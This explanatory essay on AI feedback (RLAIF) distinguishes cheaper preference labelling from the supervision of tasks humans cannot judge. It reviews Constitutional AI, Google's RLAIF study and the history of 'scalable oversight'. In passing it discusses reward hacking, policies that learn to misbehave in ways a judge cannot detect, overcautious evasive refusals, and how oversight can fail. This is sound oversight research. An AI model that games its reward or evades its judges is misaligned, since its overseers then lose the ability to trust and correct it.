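# AI feedback as cheaper preference data and as supervision of tasks humans cannot judge

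## What is AI feedback, and what two claims are made for it?

AI feedback is the use of one language model's judgements to train another. To train a chatbot to give better answers, a developer needs data on which answers are better. Before 2022, that data came mostly from people, who read pairs of answers and marked the one they preferred. With AI feedback, a language model does some or all of the marking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, coined the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) in 2022. Lambert (2025) now counts it as a default way of training in his textbook on these methods, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

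Developers give two reasons for using AI feedback. The modest one is that a model produces labels more cheaply, quickly and consistently than human raters do. The ambitious one is that a model can supervise work that people cannot judge at all. It is easy to mistake evidence for the modest claim for evidence for the ambitious one, and two pieces of work help distinguish them.

One is a summary of a short post. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reprints a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who wants tips for his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Another model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle and that he is nervous, but leaves out how recently they met. Readers may disagree about which is better, but they can all check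 the post in half a minute to see what each summary kept and left out.

The other example is hypothetical. Suppose a clinic wants a program to manage its appointments, and a model offers two versions, each several thousand lines long. Version A is tidy and well commented, but it gives two patients the same slot if their requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. Version B is plainer and doesn't have this flaw. Most readers would pick version A, as would many programmers in a hurry. Stiennon and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem in 2020. They wrote that the facts a summarizing model makes up are fairly easy to spot, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

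### How human feedback trains a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already do the task to some extent, usually because developers have trained it on examples of good responses. This model is called the policy, and the rest of the procedure improves it. Given the beach post, the policy writes two summaries, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A person reads both and picks one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Stiennon and colleagues released almost 65,000 such comparisons.

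Nobody could afford to have a person read every response the policy writes during training, so the labels go into a second model, the reward model, which learns to give any response a score. It is typically a language model whose output layer developers have swapped for one that produces a single number. Training pushes down this quantity, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

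Here r is the score, and the formula subtracts the score of the summary the rater rejected from the score of the one the rater chose. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this gap into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a rater would make this choice. The negative logarithm turns the probability into a penalty, called the loss. If the two summaries score the same, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen summary leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score would change nothing.

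The formula has no term for whether the rater was right. If raters choose the program that double-books patients, the loss falls as the reward model learns to score that program above the correct one.

The last step trains the policy against the score. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score:

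reward = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, and π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model, respectively, give to that summary. The penalty reduces the reward for a summary that the policy is much more likely to write than the starting model was, and β sets how much. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited range of text, and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. Without it, a policy trained to maximize those scores can produce text that scores well but reads badly, which is known as reward hacking.

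Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labels. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). These methods still need a person or an AI model to supply the labels.

### What changes when a model supplies the labels

In RLAIF, a language model, the AI labeller, reads the two summaries and picks one. The standard version changes nothing else about RLHF, so the loss and the penalty stay the same. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the Anthropic paper that introduced the term RLAIF, describes its reinforcement learning stage as RLHF with AI judgements about harm in place of human ones. In statistical terms, according to Liu and colleagues, RLHF fits a reward model to the probability that a human prefers one response to another, and RLAIF substitutes the probability that an AI does. Bai and colleagues observe that even under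 RLHF, the rewards during training come from a model. That model has already learned from tens of thousands of human labels.

Developers have used AI feedback in three main forms, which differ in what the labeller receives and in what happens to its verdict.

Bai and colleagues gave their AI labeller a constitution, a written set of about ten principles. For each pair of responses to a harmful request, they asked it a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a given principle. They used the probabilities it assigned to the two options as the label. They used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness, so their reward model was trained on both.

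The second form uses an off-the-shelf model with no constitution and no special training for the job. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) showed such a model a post and two summaries, asked which summary was better, and measured how likely it was to write "1" or "2" next. A label could therefore be a split such as 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a single choice. The order of the summaries affected the model's choice, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This form is close to the constitutional one, because the study's longer instructions defined coherence, accuracy and coverage much as a rating guide for human workers would, and a rating guide is also a written standard for the labeller to apply.

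Direct scoring, the third form, does change the pipeline, because it removes the reward model. Lee and colleagues also had the labeller rate each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy was training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gave each one, so 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 produced a score of 7.4. They then rescaled the score to lie between −1 and 1. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which become less accurate as the policy's responses drift away from the samples they were trained on. But the labeller has to run throughout training instead of once beforehand. Rubrics, which Lambert dates to late 2024 and 2025, extend this idea by giving the scoring model a list of criteria for each prompt.

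### The label-volume claim

The label-volume claim has three parts, and each can fail without the others.

The first claim is that AI feedback costs less than human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair of summaries cost $0.06 with AI and $0.67 with a human, at 2023 prices. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a synthetic example at between one and two cents, including generating the text, and that of a human example at about $1.30. They estimated the human figure from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and it covers only labour. Price per label doesn't measure how useful the labels are for training, so a better test is to spend the same amount on each kind of data and compare the resulting models, which is how Banerjee and colleagues designed their study. The claim would fail if human labels produced the better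 model at equal cost, or if AI labels needed so much human checking that the saving disappeared.

The speed of AI feedback matters most when developers change what they are training a model to do. Bai and colleagues wanted to alter the training objective without collecting new human labels each time. With a constitution, they could edit a sentence and run the labeller again. A developer can test the speed claim by timing how long it takes to get from a changed instruction to a usable set of labels. The claim would be wrong if the labeller's prompt took weeks of tuning against new human labels.

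A consistent labeller gives the same pair the same verdict every time. Banerjee and colleagues had their labeller judge each pair 32 times with the order of the responses shuffled, and on average 92% of the votes on helpfulness and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers judging summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time. These results don't establish whether models are more consistent than people, because the first compares a model with itself and the second compares different people. A fair test would give the same pairs, reordered, to the same human raters a second time. Models can also be inconsistent. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, their smallest labeller chose the same position again in 56% of cases, which means it changed its verdict.

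The label-volume claim also has a condition that usually goes unstated, which is that the labels must be good enough that people like the resulting policy about as well as one trained on human labels. Without that condition, a rule that always picks the longer summary would satisfy the claim, because it is free, instant and consistent, even though nobody would want to train on its labels. The condition is simple to test for summaries, because people can read a post and the summaries from both policies and say which they prefer.

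### The oversight claim

The oversight claim is that AI feedback reliably supervises tasks whose results humans cannot judge. Bai and colleagues raised this possibility in the same paper where they offered AI supervision as a more efficient alternative to human labels. They said the supervisor would have to keep pace with the capability of the model it supervises and stay aligned with its developers' intended goals.

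In the case of the clinic's program, either condition could fail alone. The labeller might be unable to trace what happens when two booking requests collide, or it might be able to and still pick version A because its training favoured tidy code. A successful test would also hold only for the pair of models tested, since next year's policy may have flaws that this year's labeller cannot find.

Testing the claim requires ground truth, meaning a correct verdict established without relying on the judge being tested. For the program, that could come from the engineer who planted the flaw, or from a script that sends two booking requests at once and counts the confirmations. The claim gains support if the AI labeller picks the sound program in most such pairs, including pairs where unaided people pick the flawed one, and if a policy trained on those labels writes programs with fewer real flaws.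 It loses support if tidy code misleads the labeller as it misleads people. The most damaging result would be a score that rises throughout training while the number of double bookings stays the same or grows. A good average is not enough to show that the labeller judges "reliably", because a labeller that catches most bugs but always misses timing collisions would train the policy to accept them.

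### Why agreement with raters tests only one of the claims

Researchers usually check an AI labeller by comparing its labels with human preferences. Lee and colleagues call their measure "AI Labeler Alignment". It scores each label 1 if it matches the human preference and 0 if it does not, then averages the scores.

Agreement with human judgement is a sensible measure for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing summaries that are as good as possible by the researchers' own judgement, so carefully collected human opinion comes close to being the ground truth, and a labeller that often departs from it is doing the job badly. Banerjee and colleagues apply the same logic when they warn that a self-consistent judge need not reflect human preferences, and they check the model that scored their results against two human annotators.

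The human label for the program may be wrong. If the rater picks version A, which is flawed, the measure gives a 1 to an AI judge that also picks A and a 0 to one that finds the flaw and picks version B.

Let h be the share of pairs in which the rater picks the sound program, and a the share in which the AI judge does. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on a share ha + (1 − h)(1 − a) of the pairs. The table compares a perfect judge, one that flips a coin, and one that has exactly the rater's preferences.

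| How often the rater is right | Agreement of a perfect judge | Agreement of a coin flip | Agreement of a judge with the rater's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 100% |

When raters are right 90% of the time, as they might be with obvious errors in summaries, a good judge agrees with them more often than a useless one does. When they are right 50% of the time, a perfect judge and a coin flip agree with them equally often. At 30%, which can happen if polish misleads raters more often than not, the coin flip agrees with them more often than the perfect judge does. In every case, a judge that repeats the raters' mistakes gets the highest agreement score. This is a real concern because a judge trained on human writing and human preferences may well have picked up the human weakness for tidy code and confident comments.

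Asking people to compare the finished policies has the same problem. Lee and colleagues measured success by how often human evaluators preferred one policy's output to another's, which suits summaries and dialogue. On the clinic's program, the same evaluators would favour whichever policy had learned to make flawed output look neat.

So a test of the oversight claim needs known correct answers from outside the comparison, which are unavailable for tasks that nobody can check. Researchers instead use problems that an expert or a machine can verify but the people supervising cannot. They then have to argue that a labeller that does well on these problems will also do well on tasks that even experts cannot check.

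## How did the two claims come to be run together?

Both claims are called "scalable oversight", a phrase older than RLAIF. It first described a shortage of human time. Researchers later used it for a shortage of human ability as well, and by the time Anthropic introduced AI feedback in December 2022 it covered both. An AI labeller clearly helps with the shortage of time, so it could fairly be called scalable oversight. But readers who knew the newer meaning could take the phrase to mean that it helped with the shortage of ability, which nobody had shown.

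### A shortage of time

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts AI accidents by where the designers went wrong. In one group, the designer knows the right objective, or can at least find it out by asking a person, but asking often is too expensive. The system then has to extrapolate from a few samples and may do so badly. The paper calls this problem "scalable supervision" in its abstract and "scalable oversight" in its body.

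"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. The designer wants to know how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the robot learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether there is any visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug would do well on that check, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection.

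Amodei and colleagues suggested training the robot on a small number of real evaluations while still judging it on everything it does. The simplest experiment they proposed was to reward a program on only a random 10% of its attempts to balance a pole, and see whether it learned nearly as fast as with a reward every time. They also suggested training a model to predict the missing rewards, which is what a reward model does. Ordinary RLHF is therefore already a form of scalable oversight in the 2016 sense. So is an AI labeller, as long as somebody still carries out the slow inspection now and then, because otherwise nobody would learn that visible dirt was no longer a good guide to whether the office was clean. The inspection is reliable in this example, since a user with a few hours can tell whether the office is clean.

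### A shortage of ability

Two years later, several of the same people were writing about tasks where a few hours would not be enough. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) distinguished tasks that a program can score, such as Go, tasks that a person can score, and tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system. One person cannot understand enough of such a problem to judge a proposed solution, and waiting several years to see how it turns out gives feedback too slowly to learn from. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) raised the concern that an answer's flaws may be too subtle for a person to notice. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gave machine code, folded proteins and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem as examples of outcomes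 that people cannot easily evaluate.

Each group proposed a way to help humans judge. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results into a better answer than the model could have produced alone. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats. In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides who won. In recursive reward modelling, a person trains an assistant on a simpler task and uses it to help evaluate the next, more capable model.

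These proposals dealt with cost separately. Christiano and colleagues trained an extra model to imitate the human's part in the procedure, which reduced the expert's workload. Irving and colleagues listed the expense of human time among the things their simple version of debate left out, and suggested letting a model trained on human verdicts judge most of the debates. They thought this model could be less capable than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Leike and colleagues went further and made "scalable" and "economical" two different requirements. A scalable method keeps working on agents with superhuman abilities, and an economical one puts developers at no disadvantage in cost or performance.

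The cheap AI judge already existed in 2018, as an addition to a procedure meant to make hard questions possible to judge. Standard RLAIF uses the judge without that procedure.

Even then, the two claims were not fully separate. To illustrate tasks that people struggle to evaluate, Leike and colleagues imagined training an agent to write a fantasy novel. They called giving it a reward "very difficult and expensive", because somebody would have to read the whole book. But most people who like fantasy can judge a novel once they have read it, and Leike and colleagues themselves say that most educated people could do the assistant's work of summarizing the plot and checking the grammar. The novel was meant to illustrate a task that is hard for people to judge, like the protein problem, but it is closer to the office-cleaning problem, where judging is merely expensive.

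*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) uses "scalable oversight" in both senses on the same page. It recommends learning from partly labelled data as a first step towards scalable oversight because it is efficient, then adds that for an artificial general intelligence the issue is safety and no longer data or human effort. A year later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) adopted the newer sense as the definition in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an Anthropic paper. They defined scalable oversight as the ability to supervise models reliably even after they reach broadly human-level performance, and cited Amodei and colleagues, who had defined the term differently. Their list of candidate techniques does not include plain AI labelling. It does include debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling and questioning the model in conversation,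 all of which leave a person to make or guide the judgement.

Surveys soon presented both meanings together. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines scalable oversight in terms of limited "resources and bandwidth", then immediately discusses the difficulty of overseeing superhuman systems. *AI Alignment* (2023) traces scalable oversight to two practical challenges, the cost of having people evaluate a system often and the complexity of what the system does. This is a reasonable way to describe a research field, but it means a method can be called scalable oversight even if it addresses only one of these challenges.

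### The two reasons in the Constitutional AI paper

Bai and colleagues published *Constitutional AI* one month after the paper by Bowman and colleagues, and the two papers share many authors. *Constitutional AI* uses the term "scaling supervision" to mean using AI to help people supervise AI more efficiently, with less but better human input.

Bai and colleagues give two reasons for using AI supervision. The first is that it may be more efficient than collecting human feedback, which would let people concentrate on a small amount of careful oversight. The second is that AI systems already match or exceed people at some tasks and will do so at more, so developers need ways to oversee them. For this second problem, Bai and colleagues say only that scaling supervision "may be one possibility" if the supervisor keeps pace and stays aligned, and they italicize the "if".

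The passage is careful, but its definition fits only the efficiency reason, while the term it defines covers both reasons. Even the paragraph on efficiency includes a claim that is not about efficiency, that people and AI systems together might supervise better than either could alone.

The conditions apply only to the second reason. When people can judge the responses, a developer who wants cheap labels does not have to assume that the labeller is capable or aligned, because the developer can have people check a few hundred labels and drop the labeller if it does badly. This check is impossible when people cannot judge the responses, so the developer needs other grounds for believing that the labeller can find what people miss and will report it.

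The conditions are also hard to meet together. Requiring an aligned supervisor raises the question of who supervised the supervisor, which the essay *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives one natural answer, which is to have the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judge the new one. But the previous generation is usually weaker, so a developer who picks an older model because it is better understood is less likely to have a supervisor that has kept pace. Choosing the newest model for its ability means giving up some of the reasons for trusting it.

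Bai and colleagues themselves warned that scaling supervision automates decisions further and may well obscure them. They hoped that having the model reason step by step would make its decisions easier to follow. But their experiment, which trained a model to respond harmlessly to harmful requests, did not test the warning or the hope where they matter, on tasks people cannot judge. The researchers had themselves ranked the responses on which they first tried out their AI labellers, and crowdworkers were able to compare the finished models.

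### The conditions drop out

*Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, describes several ways human feedback might fall short. People might not know enough to give accurate feedback, the system might fool them, or they might be able to judge correctly with enough effort but not on the scale required. Anthropic called all of this the problem of scalable oversight, but it listed the problems separately, so a reader can still ask which of them a given method addresses.

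Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) explained the method to the public. The post lists several shortcomings of human feedback, including that it "does not scale efficiently". It says that as models produce more responses or more complex ones, crowdworkers would struggle to keep up with them or fully understand them. Keeping up with more responses is a different problem from understanding more complex ones, but the post presents both as one problem of efficiency, and its next section offers AI feedback as the response.

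The post then calls Constitutional AI "a successful example of scalable oversight" because Anthropic had used AI supervision instead of human supervision to train a model to respond appropriately to hostile inputs. That is true, and it supports the claim in the 2016 sense, since a small amount of human input had guided a large amount of training. It does not support the claim in the sense that Anthropic's own researchers had given the term six months earlier. It would show reliable supervision past human level only if the AI supervisor had caught things that people could not, and Anthropic's crowdworkers could already tell whether a model had helped someone break into a neighbour's wifi.

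The post mentions neither of the conditions from December. The experiment would have given the same result even if both were false of every more capable model. The post's next sentence is more modest and calls the result promising for the oversight of future models. The post was also an announcement for general readers, who do not expect the qualifications of a research paper. Still, a short public explanation reaches many people who will never read the paper.

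The two claims also appeared in research on plain AI labelling, usually one at a time. When Lee and colleagues offered RLAIF as a potential solution to the scalability limits of RLHF, they meant that good human labels are expensive to gather, and they tested it on tasks where people could compare the outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued instead that superhuman agents will need superhuman feedback, and proposed a model that scores its own responses. Their premise is a version of the oversight claim, but their method is AI labelling, and replacing human feedback with a model's does not by itself make the feedback superhuman.

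### Usage since 2025

Some recent work still combines cost and difficulty in one phrase. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which deals with people who describe the software they want in ordinary language and leave the programming to a model, calls evaluating a complete system "costly and capability-intensive". Both adjectives apply to checking a clinic's appointment program, but they call for different remedies. With enough money, the clinic could hire ten programmers to share the reading, but adding receptionists would not help it find two requests that collide within a few milliseconds, because none of them would have the skill to do so.

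Other researchers now define scalable oversight with hardly any reference to cost. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as protocols by which a weaker system reliably supervises a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* uses nearly the same definition, with AI systems on both sides, and models the probability of success as a function of each side's capability. It thus measures whether the supervisor keeps pace, a requirement the 2023 post had left out. Using a large model to label a small model's responses for RLAIF is useful and cheap, but by this definition it isn't scalable oversight, because the stronger system is supervising the weaker one.

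Distinguishing the two claims does not always settle which one RLAIF falls under. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) is about questions that span several specialties. No single expert can confirm the right answer, but each can rule out a wrong one in their own field. The paper presents these partial labels as useful for oversight and "not merely for cheaper labeling". Yet its survey of earlier work lists RLAIF as a scalable oversight protocol, alongside debate and weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong model on a weaker one's labels).

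Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* separates the two claims most clearly. It uses "amplified oversight" for methods that aim for feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited time to reflect. In its example, a second AI points to a flaw in a few lines of a legal contract several thousand pages long, and a person checks those lines. The paper discusses cheap AI judges separately, as a way to extend expensive oversight to many more cases. It expects these judges to be less accurate than that oversight and typically weaker than the systems they judge. It therefore says they should recognize cases they can't judge reliably and ask for guidance, whereas amplified oversight has to deliver the verdict itself. Constitutional AI nonetheless appears in both categories, once as a relative of AI critique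 and once as a cheap substitute for costly oversight. This is partly justified, because the method includes a stage in which the model criticizes and revises its own responses, but its AI labels belong in the second category.

### What volume can do for oversight

The two ideas share a name, but there are also good arguments that they belong together. One is that people can read only a tiny fraction of what a model writes, and a model that behaves well on average may still do serious harm on rare occasions. The Google DeepMind paper gives this as the main reason for using cheap judges. Even if some method let people judge any single action correctly, applying it to every action would cost too much.

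An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a model produces a million responses in training, one in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and people have time to read 1,000. They have roughly a 10% chance of seeing even one of the 100 harmful responses. Now suppose an AI labeller reads all million, catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so that it flags about 10,050 in total. If people read a random 1,000 of those, they can expect to see about five harmful responses. The labeller is mediocre, and nearly everything it flags is harmless, but it still greatly improves human oversight because it is cheap enough to run on every response.

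This connects the two claims more strongly than the usual remark that AI labels save money. But the connection holds only if people can recognize a harmful response when they see it, and if the labeller catches some failures of every kind. According to the Google DeepMind paper, a judge that flags a bad behaviour only half the time has probably flagged it often enough to train the behaviour away. A flaw that the labeller always misses, like the double bookings, survives however many programs the labeller reads.

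Training on the labeller's verdicts makes this worse. When bad behaviour seems to disappear, the policy may have improved, or it may have learned to misbehave in ways the judge cannot detect. The Google DeepMind paper therefore recommends checking the finished model with techniques that were not used in training. It adds that judges matter most in unfamiliar situations, where there is the least reason to expect them to be accurate. Coverage therefore extends supervision to many more cases of the kinds the labeller already handles, but not to kinds of failure that neither the labeller nor the people behind it can recognize.

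### Difficulty as a matter of cost

The other argument is that there is no sharp line between work that would take people too long to judge and work they cannot judge at all. Shlegeris made it in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), six years after his paper on amplification. He wrote that people usually explain scalable oversight by imagining a very powerful AI whose actions have properties too subtle for humans to understand. He thought the more central case was an AI that takes too many actions for people to study each one closely, even though they could understand any single action given enough time. A commenter gave the example of an AI that fixes a bug in a large codebase. To tell whether the fix is good or quietly adds a security hole, a reviewer has to understand the surrounding code, the tests and perhaps the record of everything the AI did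 along the way.

On this view, a developer's budget for checking each action determines which flaws the checks will find. A better method finds more flaws for the same money, or the same flaws for less. Shlegeris looked at it this way because he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not vastly smarter than people. He found it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go unnoticed if a company spent its whole AI budget examining it, but very plausible that it would go unnoticed in the few minutes of attention it would actually get.

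The argument largely holds for the clinic's program. Suppose an engineer needs two days to find the double-booking flaw but has only ten minutes per program. In ten minutes the engineer picks the tidy version, so for practical purposes humans cannot judge this work. But the developer can pay an engineer to spend the full two days on each of twenty programs chosen at random, then check whether the AI labeller reaches the same verdicts. If it does, that is direct evidence that cheap labels supply oversight that would have been too expensive to get from people. For tasks in this middle range, the oversight claim can be tested in the ordinary way, and a developer whose labeller passes the test is justified in making both claims.

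The test can't catch flaws that the two-day review misses. If a program has a flaw that would take a year to find, the engineer will approve it, and so will a labeller that agrees with the engineer. Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would cost more than the project's entire budget, and that for those it makes no difference whether people say they can't afford to oversee them or could never do it.

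Not every difficulty can be reduced to human time, either. In a comment on the post, a co-author of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) agreed with Shlegeris and called the paper the purest quantitative case. It measures supervision by the number of questions the judge has to ask human raters. The co-author added that other kinds of difficulty return with obfuscated arguments. In such an argument, a claim rests on many smaller claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The opponent can only guess where the error is, so the judge never gets the one small question that would settle the debate.

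The argument from degree favours AI labels only if they lower the price of a correct verdict, and the saving that Lee and colleagues estimated is on the price of a label. If an AI labeller makes the same mistake as a hurried engineer at a tenth of the cost, hurried review becomes cheaper but the double bookings remain. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn more from each example, the best way to train the early powerful systems might be to use far fewer labels than developers use now and spend much more on each.

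## Are AI labels cheaper, and as good as human ones where people can judge?

AI labels cost at most a tenth as much as human ones. It is harder to tell whether they are as good, even for tasks that anyone can judge, such as summarization. In the cleanest experiment, people liked policies trained on either kind of label equally well, but in another, human labels did better. The experiment that introduced RLAIF provides useful evidence about speed but little about quality, because its human labels were collected under different instructions from those used in its final test.

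### The Constitutional AI experiment

Bai and colleagues built their harmlessness labels from 42,496 prompts that people wrote to provoke bad behaviour and 140,335 similar prompts that a model wrote. For each of these 182,831 prompts, their chatbot produced two responses and the AI labeller compared them using one of the constitution's sixteen principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the labeller had to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness.

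For the final evaluation, crowdworkers held conversations in which two models each replied at every turn, and they picked the more helpful or the more harmless reply, depending on the test. The researchers converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, which are chess-style ratings where only the difference between two scores is meaningful. At the same level of helpfulness, the constitutional policy scored as more harmless than an RLHF policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

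The human labels were at a disadvantage in this test. They came from an earlier Anthropic project in which crowdworkers chose the more harmless of two replies. Workers often chose replies such as "I can't answer that" because they harm nobody, and models trained on those choices learned to dodge sensitive questions. Bai and colleagues considered this a fault and designed the constitutional policy to avoid evasion from the start. For the new test, they told crowdworkers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that engaged with the question and explained its objection. The RLHF policy was therefore trained on labels collected under different instructions from those used to judge it.

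The paper discloses all of this and suggests that growing evasiveness may be why the RLHF policy's harmlessness score fell later in training. It also discloses that the older labels came mainly from workers on Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while workers from Surge AI ran the new test.

The two policies also differed before reinforcement learning began, because only the constitutional policy had already been trained on responses that a model had criticized and rewritten. The human labels did work as intended on a measure that did not penalize evasion. The researchers trained a model to predict how harmful people would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and by its scores both policies became less harmful as training went on.

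The experiment therefore compares two sets of instructions and two training procedures as much as it compares AI labels with human ones. To find out whether people or the AI follow the same instructions better, Bai and colleagues would have had to pay people for fresh labels under the new instructions.

### Changing the instructions

The speed of AI labels matters most when the labelling standard changes, because collecting new human labels is expensive. Anthropic had decided that its chatbot should stop dodging questions, but Bai and colleagues trained their RLHF policy on existing human labels that favoured evasive answers. Their AI labeller could apply the new standard as soon as they had written it down.

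When they trained a policy for too long, it became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or it added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and they report that the replies seemed to improve, but they give no measurement. Neither they nor Lee and colleagues give timings to support their claim that AI labelling is faster than human labelling.

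Some of the time saved goes into finding a good prompt. Lee and colleagues tried eleven prompts for judging summaries, and their AI labeller's agreement with human raters ranged from 69.8% to 78.0%. The worst prompt did poorly even though it included eight worked examples. Small differences in agreement also mattered. When the researchers trained one policy on labels from the 78.0% prompt and another on labels from a plainer prompt with 76.1% agreement, human evaluators preferred the first policy's summaries 59% of the time.

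The researchers could rank these prompts only because they already had thousands of human labels for the task. A developer with no human labels for a new task would have to collect some before knowing whether the labeller was following the instructions. So the evidence for speed is good when a developer revises a standard the labeller can already apply, but weak when the task is new.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

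Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of label more directly by having a large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, label pairs of responses that people had already labelled. For each of three tasks, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each reward model to train a copy of the same small policy. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, with human labels from Stiennon and colleagues, and helpful conversation and harmless conversation, both with human labels from the earlier Anthropic project.

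Human evaluators made the final judgement here too. For summaries and helpful conversation, they ranked responses from several policies from best to worst, without ties. Many responses in the harmlessness task were equally safe, so evaluators marked each one as harmless or harmful. Three people assessed each of roughly 2,000 sets of responses. The baseline in this table is the policy before reinforcement learning.

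| Result | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

Evaluators who compared the two trained policies directly preferred the RLAIF policy 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

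The adjustment for length matters because people tend to prefer longer summaries, and the RLAIF and RLHF summaries averaged 164 and 161 characters, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each preference from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate win rates for summaries of equal length. Since a 50% win rate means no lead, the adjustment removed more than half of each policy's lead over the baseline. But it reduced both leads by about the same amount. In the direct comparison, the RLAIF policy's win rate against the RLHF policy fell only from 50% to 47% for summaries and from 52% to 50% for helpful conversation. On a fourth dataset, the Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement after the correction for length.

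Harmlessness is the only task with a clear winner, and the confound in the Constitutional AI experiment does not explain the result. The human labels came from the same Anthropic project and also rewarded evasive replies. But evasive replies are harmless, and the test measured only harmlessness, so these labels should, if anything, have helped the RLHF policy.

One possible explanation is that human judgements of harm are unusually inconsistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often answer without holding a settled opinion, particularly on questions of value. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If human labels are this inconsistent, labels from an AI that applies one written standard throughout could well produce a better policy. Lee and colleagues did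 not test this explanation.

Lee and colleagues also held back some human labels from training and checked how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response people had preferred. Reward models trained on human labels did better than those trained on AI labels on all three tasks, with 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpful conversation and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmless conversation. They thought this natural, since the held-back labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Yet the RLHF policies were no more popular than the policies trained on AI labels. Reward model accuracy also did not predict which of the two summary prompts would work better. The plainer prompt produced the more accurate reward model, at 77.9% against 74.2%, but evaluators liked its policy less. To find out which labels are better, a developer has to train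 the policies and show people the results.

The labeller's 78% agreement with people on summaries also comes from an easy set of pairs. The original raters had recorded their confidence on a nine-point scale, and Lee and colleagues measured agreement only on pairs rated 1, 2, 8 or 9, the two points at either end. They then compared the 78% with an estimate that people agree with one another 73–77% of the time. That comparison favours the labeller unless the human estimate also left out the close calls. Lee and colleagues trained the reward models on the full set of pairs, so the filter does not affect the comparison of finished policies.

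The researchers noticed that the RLHF policy's summaries sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, and that the RLAIF policy's summaries sometimes contained run-on sentences. A blind check on 70 examples found no significant difference between the policies. The researchers had also used an AI judge to help choose which version of each policy to test, so AI feedback influenced the selection of even the RLHF policy.

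Lee and colleagues do not extend their conclusion to high-stakes work. They warn that a model trained on AI labels can pick up the labeller's biases and amplify them. In fields such as medicine and law, they think the standard should be human experts who are trained for the job and follow strict policies.

### Position bias

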